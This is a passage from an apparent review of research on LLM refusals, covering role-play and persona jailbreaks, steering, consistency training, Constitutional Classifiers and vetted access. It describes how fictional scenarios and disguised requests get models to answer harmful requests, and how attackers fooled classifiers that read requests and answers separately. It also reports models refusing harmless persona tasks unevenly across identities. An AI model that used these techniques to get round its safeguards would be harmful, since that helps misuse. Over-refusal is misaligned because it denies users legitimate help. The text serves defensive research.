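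The researchers calculated ρ over the words of the request and over the tokens that mark the start of the model's answer. When role-play overturned a refusal, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the answer when the model still refused. The activations over the request therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but little of that distinction remained at the start of the answer.

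Changing the activations at the start of the answer also changed whether the model refused. Adding back the missing difference restored refusals in up to 100% of the cases where the model had stopped refusing, though the researchers tested this on the same requests they had used to find the direction. In a later experiment on new requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B (components that carry information between tokens) with the outputs from a prompt without the fictional scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points.

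Chowdhury and colleagues also tested how the persona, the scenario and the instructions about how to respond each affect a role-play prompt. The effect of each part depended on the others, but the persona contributed least in these prompts. Adding instructions to a scenario raised harmful answers by 53.7 points on average, and adding a scenario to instructions raised them by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised them by only 12.4.

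The main comparison is flawed because the plain requests came with a standard system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts didn't. Some of the change may come from the missing message. However, Gemma received no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with a ρ of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer. The experiment on the parts of a role-play also avoided this flaw by keeping the system message constant.

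### Where the accounts agree and differ

Zhong and Li's results and those of Chowdhury and colleagues both suggest that a model can fail to refuse even though its activations still carry information about the harm. Both groups also restored refusals by intervening late in the process of producing an answer. Zhong and Li intervened in the later layers through which the model processes each token, while Chowdhury and colleagues intervened at a later position in the text. Chowdhury and colleagues' finding fits with Qi and colleagues' evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

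Zhong and Li found that the compliant persona is nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.100 in Llama and 0.127 in Qwen. Adding the persona therefore moves the model slightly towards the assistant, whereas the role-based jailbreak that Lu and colleagues traced moved it away. A cap on the Assistant Axis would probably not block the compliant persona, because the cap acts only when the model's projection onto the axis falls too low.

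The refusal direction is also nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with similarities of −0.118 and −0.060. This may explain why steering towards the assistant mostly produced harmless answers and few extra refusals. A persona can apparently weaken safety in at least two ways, by moving the model away from its assistant character or by making the assistant more compliant. It isn't clear which happened in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-plays.

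Results from steering may not carry over to prompts. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 personalities in three ways: by describing them in the system prompt, by adding harmless example dialogues to the description, and by steering. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Description | Description and examples | Steering |
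|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method for Llama-3.1-8B, in which Zhong and Li found their strongest effect, but the least dangerous for both Qwen models. Llama gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when Li and colleagues prompted it with a description of a highly conscientious and agreeable personality, and 81.8% of the time when they steered it towards that personality. They found that Llama's direction for conscientiousness points partly away from its refusal direction, so steering towards the trait also pushes the model away from refusing, while describing the trait in a prompt does not.

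Prompted personalities ranked in broadly the same order across models. Careless characters were among the worst, giving unsafe answers 35% to 47% of the time. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters gave unsafe answers in 15% to 18% of prompted cases, so reasoning before answering gave only partial protection.

### Personas that strengthen refusals

A persona can also make a model refuse more. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that giving models the role of a "Safety Monitor" raised refusals of JailbreakBench attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. The shortest description of the role raised refusals by 8.9 percentage points, half as much as the full description. Two reasoning models that had lost their safety training never refused in any role, so a protective persona seems to work only if the model already has some tendency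 to refuse.

The JailbreakBench figures don't show whether the Safety Monitor also refused more harmless requests. The role may mainly lower the model's threshold for refusing, as system prompts tend to do. Assigning a role can also reduce accuracy. When Hu and colleagues cast models as experts, accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest role descriptions and to 66.3% with the longest.

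Training can build a protective persona into the model itself. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent an honest, kind and polite character and answer about 600 personality and values questions as that character. They turned these into everyday situations, such as attending a gathering in a new neighbourhood, added 240 refusals written in the character's voice, and trained models on the result. For comparison, they trained the same models on a nearly identical amount of text made up of ordinary conversations and ordinary refusals of the same 240 requests.

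The table compares the two kinds of training in base models, with the result for ordinary training first. The second column shows the average result across five sets of harmful requests, some with jailbreaks. The third column shows the result when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening for the model's answer.

| Model | Attack success | Attack success with agreeable opening | Safe XSTest prompts fully answered |
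|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3% / 8.7% | 42.6% / 16.5% | 30.0% / 54.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 7.7% / 1.8% | 65.1% / 23.3% | 24.4% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% / 14.4% | 41.3% / 19.6% | 24.0% / 35.6% |
| LRC-4B | 22.2% / 18.8% | 12.7% / 5.0% | 49.6% / 48.8% |

The safe role made every model more robust when its answer began by agreeing to the request, so the models depend less on opening with a refusal. In three of the four, the role also cut false refusals considerably. The role may not account for all of the improvement, because its refusals also explain what is wrong with a request, and Kim and Kim found that training on reasons reduces false refusals without a persona.

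Pang and colleagues also gave LRC-4B the same character through a system prompt. This lowered average attack success from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training lowered it to 18.8%. An attacker's prompt can compete with a role given only as an instruction, whereas a trained role affects how the model processes every prompt. Jailbreaks still worked on the trained LRC-4B in 45% to 48% of cases.

The benefit was smaller and less consistent in models that already had safety training. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the safe role cut average attack success from 7.5% to 3.5%, but ordinary training cut it to 0.9%. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the safe role raised the success rate of attacks that use an agreeable opening from 22.5% to 28.6%. Pang and colleagues suggest that a model with an established character has to unlearn some of it before it can adopt a new one.

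### Personas and false refusals

A persona unrelated to safety can still cause false refusals. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open-weight models to answer as people of a given gender, race, religion or disability status. The tasks were harmless: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is.

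The models refused an average of 14.68% of requests on the offensiveness task and 1.37% on the logic task. Gemma2-9B refused 13.18% of the offensiveness requests with a persona and almost none without one. Refusal rates also varied by identity, averaging 14.67% for a Black persona, 12.34% for a white one, 4.32% for a man and 4.24% for an able-bodied person across models and tasks. A model that refuses to speak as members of some groups serves those groups worse, whatever the reason for the refusal.

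The choice of model affected refusals more than the persona did. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of the time, Llama3.2-3B refused 0.10% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B never refused. Newer versions didn't always refuse less, since Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by their opening phrases, so their figures include answers in which the model declined only because it has no personal opinions or lacked context.

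### What this means for products that permit role-play

The highest jailbreak rates come from personas chosen because they are likely to comply with harmful requests. A product that offers only characters written by its developer can avoid most of those personas. Even a character that seems harmless needs testing, however, because a short description of a careless person substantially increased unsafe answers. Harmless sample dialogues may help, although in Li and colleagues' tests they worked much better on Llama and Gemma than on Qwen.

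If users can write their own characters and scenarios, the developer can't test them all in advance, so it is better to judge the request separately from the role around it. Chowdhury and colleagues found that most of the harm signal remains at the request, which suggests this is feasible. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a detector on harmful and harmless requests, with and without jailbreak text, so that it would respond only to the request. On one model, it caught all 100 prompts that an automated attack had tuned against it, and attack success fell from 15.0% to 1.0%. Giving a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked as well as steering the model. The same kind of attack, which used optimised text rather than role-play, weakened the detector on another model. Consistency training similarly teaches a model to make the same decision with or without the role.

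Restoring refusals inside the model can damage ordinary role-play. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered models to counteract the effect of a scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Activation capping may be gentler, since Qwen with capped activations still accepted the broker's role and redirected the user to lawful alternatives. But *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests a model's shift from assistant to role-play may partly rely on the same mechanism as its shift to storyteller. A strong cap could therefore make fiction blander. Developers would need to test for this directly.

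*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) found that training on role-play data that includes refusals raised an 8-billion-parameter model's safety score on adversarial conversations from 42.5 to 73.5. The training also significantly weakened the model's general abilities as an agent, which matters less for a companion app than for an assistant that also books travel or writes code.

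*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training also makes models less convincing as villains. But a villain can be frightening without giving usable instructions. A developer can therefore score a character's menace separately from the practical harm in its answers, and train the model to keep the menace without the harm.

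## Training for consistent refusals and adding outside safeguards

A developer who relaxes a model's refusals usually still wants it to decline harmful requests, however users disguise them. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a disguised request as it does to the plain one. Safety classifiers, which run outside the model, catch harmful requests it fails to refuse and harmful answers it gives.

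### Teaching a model to ignore a disguise

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's own responses as training examples, because it usually responds well to a request when no jailbreak is added.

The first version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), matches output text. The model answers the plain request, and supervised fine-tuning then makes that same answer, y, more probable after the disguised request. Training reduces the loss

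loss = −log P(y | disguised request)

The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), matches internal activations:

loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is an activation of the model in training and h₀ is the matching activation of the model before training. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching all positions made training unstable. ACT changes how the model processes the prompt. It never trains on an answer, so it doesn't specify the wording of the response. Activation capping also constrains activations, but it does so each time the model runs, whereas ACT changes the weights.

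Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. When they copied the activations from a neutral question into a run where the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

Consistency training suits developers who change their refusal policy because it draws new examples from the current model, whereas a fixed set of example refusals keeps teaching the old policy. If the model now answers a borderline request, the new examples won't include a refusal of that request. They also won't include refusals of harmful requests that the relaxed model answers by mistake, so consistency training can't fix a policy that has become too loose.

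### Results against DPO and ordinary fine-tuning

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues disguised HarmBench requests in several ways and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They compared consistency training with DPO, which used the response to the plain request as the chosen response and the response to the disguised request as the rejected one. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on responses from an older model.

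The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, and Gemma 3 27B. Attack success is the average of two jailbreak tests, and the next column gives the average result on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. d′ and c are calculated from these averages, assuming every safe response counts as a refusal.

| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | d′ | c |
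|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 57.5% | 93.8% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Older model's responses | 12.6% | 85.1% | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no extra training | 66.0% | 95.1% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Older model's responses | 11.8% | 76.6% | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| DPO | 9.9% | 81.1% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
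| ACT | 47.5% | 97.1% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| BCT | 14.7% | 91.2% | 2.4 | 0.2 |

BCT cut Gemini's attack success rate by a factor of ten, and on ClearHarm, one of the two tests, it cut the rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but also much more prone to refuse. BCT, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning gave Gemini almost the same ability to tell these requests apart (measured by d′), so they differed mostly in how readily the model refused. On Gemma, BCT preserved more of the model's helpfulness than DPO did, but somewhat more attacks succeeded.

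ACT left many jailbreaks working but did little harm to helpfulness. Gemma 3 27B even answered slightly more harmless requests after ACT. Applying ACT and BCT together to Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone, with 6.6% attack success and 75.7% of harmless requests answered.

BCT wasn't the strongest defence for every model. On Gemma 3 4B, it lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 33.7%, while fine-tuning on an older model's responses lowered it to 3.9%. Fresh examples more clearly benefited general knowledge, where BCT models scored 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points higher than models trained on older responses.

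Irpan and colleagues note that they didn't try to prevent false refusals. Developers normally do so by adding helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous to the training data. The researchers expect this would solve much of the problem, but they didn't test it. They also selected each final model using a score that combined safety and helpfulness. Some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

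The false-refusal tests used only 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so the d′ values are rough. Gemini's drop on XSTest, from 89.5% to 77.9%, could partly reflect chance, but its drop on WildJailbreak, from 98.1% to 73.1%, is too large for chance to explain.

After BCT, Gemini tended to refuse directly. After ACT, it gave more explanation and was more likely to stay in a requested role while withholding the harmful information. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT may make responses less varied because it trains on exact words. ACT's style would be more attractive for a product built around role-play if the method could stop more attacks.

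Either version might also teach a model to ignore important details in a prompt. The researchers saw only limited signs of this, but their tests weren't exhaustive.

Varied training examples can also make refusals more reliable. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found that attacks succeeded 24% of the time after a model was trained on a varied set of its own unsafe outputs, compared with 36% and 41% after training on more repetitive sets.

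### What a classifier adds to a relaxed model

A classifier can check the request before the model answers, or read the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the classifier misses it:

harmful answers delivered = share the model answers × share the classifier misses

The strict and relaxed models from the earlier example show how this changes a developer's choices. Suppose the classifier blocks too few harmless exchanges to affect the rounded figures.

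| Model | Classifier | Harmless requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| Relaxed | None | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| Relaxed | Catches 90% of harmful answers | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Relaxed | Catches 90% of plain cases, 50% of disguised ones | 5% | 2% | 28% |

A relaxed model with a good classifier is safer and more helpful than the strict model alone. This advantage disappears on disguised requests if the disguise also fools the classifier. In this example, the classifier must catch at least 54% of them for the relaxed model to match the strict one. A developer who plans to loosen a model's refusals therefore needs to test the classifier on jailbreaks that already work on the model.

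The classifier also has to cover the subjects where the developer relaxes refusals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained the classifiers below to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not offset looser refusals about fraud or self-harm.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their cost

Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. The updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later reported that this version needed 23.7% more computation and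 that a public bug bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. The earlier system checked requests and answers with separate classifiers, and the answer classifier could not see the requests. Attackers exploited this by producing exchanges in which the harm was hard to recognise from either the request or the answer alone. Such attacks can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

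The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the earlier system. The second change was to screen in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

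The third change replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the activations the model has already computed:

p(harmful) = σ(W · h + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training, h contains activations from every layer, and σ converts the result into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

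A single odd token can distort a probe's score, so training averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time. Training also puts most weight on the positions with the highest harm scores. Otherwise the probe would learn to flag the innocent opening of a harmful conversation.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block the exchange. Combining the probe and classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers gave more similar results, so combining them helped less.

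The table compares the four designs. It shows computation relative to the earlier system's overhead, not to the total computation needed to run the model. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computation | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
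| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

If the earlier system here used about as much computation as the 2025 version, the final one adds only around 0.8% to the computation needed to run the model, so the extra computation is a minor objection to using classifiers.

The final system would have refused about 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 version, but their own rebuilt copy of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the new architecture, which refuses slightly more queries than the exchange classifier does.

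Some of the blocked queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals must be below 0.05% of traffic. But that rate is an average over all users, and the few people who ask a chatbot about pathogens or toxic chemicals for legitimate work will be wrongly blocked far more often than everyone else. In tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

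The security results are encouraging, but they include too few discoveries to show how much safer the final system is than the earlier one. People paid to attack the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the earlier system's rate, that many attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

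Participants in the payment scheme can also miss jailbreaks that specialists find. In attacks on the two-stage system without the probe, none of them found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert attackers outside the scheme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A classifier that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one, because each harmful answer it misses could be more useful to an attacker. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *We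 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

### Relaxed refusals for vetted users

Many requests in security work are dual-use, since a defender and an intruder may both want to know whether a flaw in a program is exploitable. If a classifier can't tell them apart from the wording of their requests, a developer can look at who is asking.

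OpenAI does this with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It says that security professionals who pass its vetting get fewer classifier refusals when they use GPT-5.5 for authorised work, though requests that could enable real-world harm remain restricted. Ordinary users keep the stricter screening, so relaxing refusals this way doesn't in itself make jailbreaks easier for them.

Vetting users can reduce the share of harmful people among those asking a question. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask a certain question are harmless, and vetting admits 80% of them and 5% of the others. The harmful share then falls from 5% to about 0.3% among those admitted. The developer can let the model answer far more freely, even though it is no better at judging the question. However, vetting also excludes 19 of the harmless people, and its benefit depends on approved users keeping control of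 their accounts.

Developers can restrict the most capable tools in the same way. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full cyber abilities. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that security researchers set. The company gives trusted defenders wider access and uses safeguards to detect misuse and block high-risk activity.

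A trained limit on scope allows the model to attack only systems that its user has permission to test. Unlike an ordinary refusal, this decision depends more on authorisation than on the subject of the request, so an attacker might try to fake the authorisation instead of disguising the request.

### Open-weight models without outside screening

Both classifiers and vetting depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, vetting, or refusal-gated decoding. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer can't add a new filter to copies already downloaded.

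In the worked example, these models therefore correspond to the relaxed model without a classifier. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index scores them on their own refusals for the same reason. A developer that releases weights has less room to relax refusals than one that offers the same model only through a screened service.

Consistency training has an advantage here because it changes the weights themselves, so people who use the model as released get the added resistance to jailbreaks without installing anything. It gives much less protection against someone willing to modify the model, since further training or suppressing the refusal direction can undo refusals.

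A company that hosts an open-weight model can still add safeguards of its own. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, propose one that works inside the model and needs no separate classifier. It watches the model's attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. If attention becomes more spread out during the answer than it was over the end of the prompt, and stays that way, the method weakens the change that one layer makes to the activations:

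h_out = h_in + ωR

R is the layer's usual change. The multiplier ω starts near 1, which leaves the model almost as it was, and falls as the signal builds up. It can go as low as −1, which reverses the change. Unlike the steering methods described earlier, TERM doesn't push every request in a direction chosen beforehand.

The table shows the average results over seven kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless requests, before and after adding TERM.

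| Model | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.7% → 63.3% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% → 68.4% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |

In the first three models, TERM both stopped most jailbreaks and reduced false refusals, which simply changing the threshold could not do. Llama also kept 94.3% of its normal speed. The gains were much smaller in some other models, and two of those in the table refused more harmless requests.

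Dang and colleagues stress that spread-out attention does not by itself show harm, because harmless answers can produce it too. Comparing each prompt with its own starting level keeps the method selective. When they removed this comparison, Llama refused 77.8% of the harmless requests. They left attacks designed around the defence, and attacks spread over several turns, to future work. An attacker who runs the model privately could switch TERM off and would need neither kind of attack.
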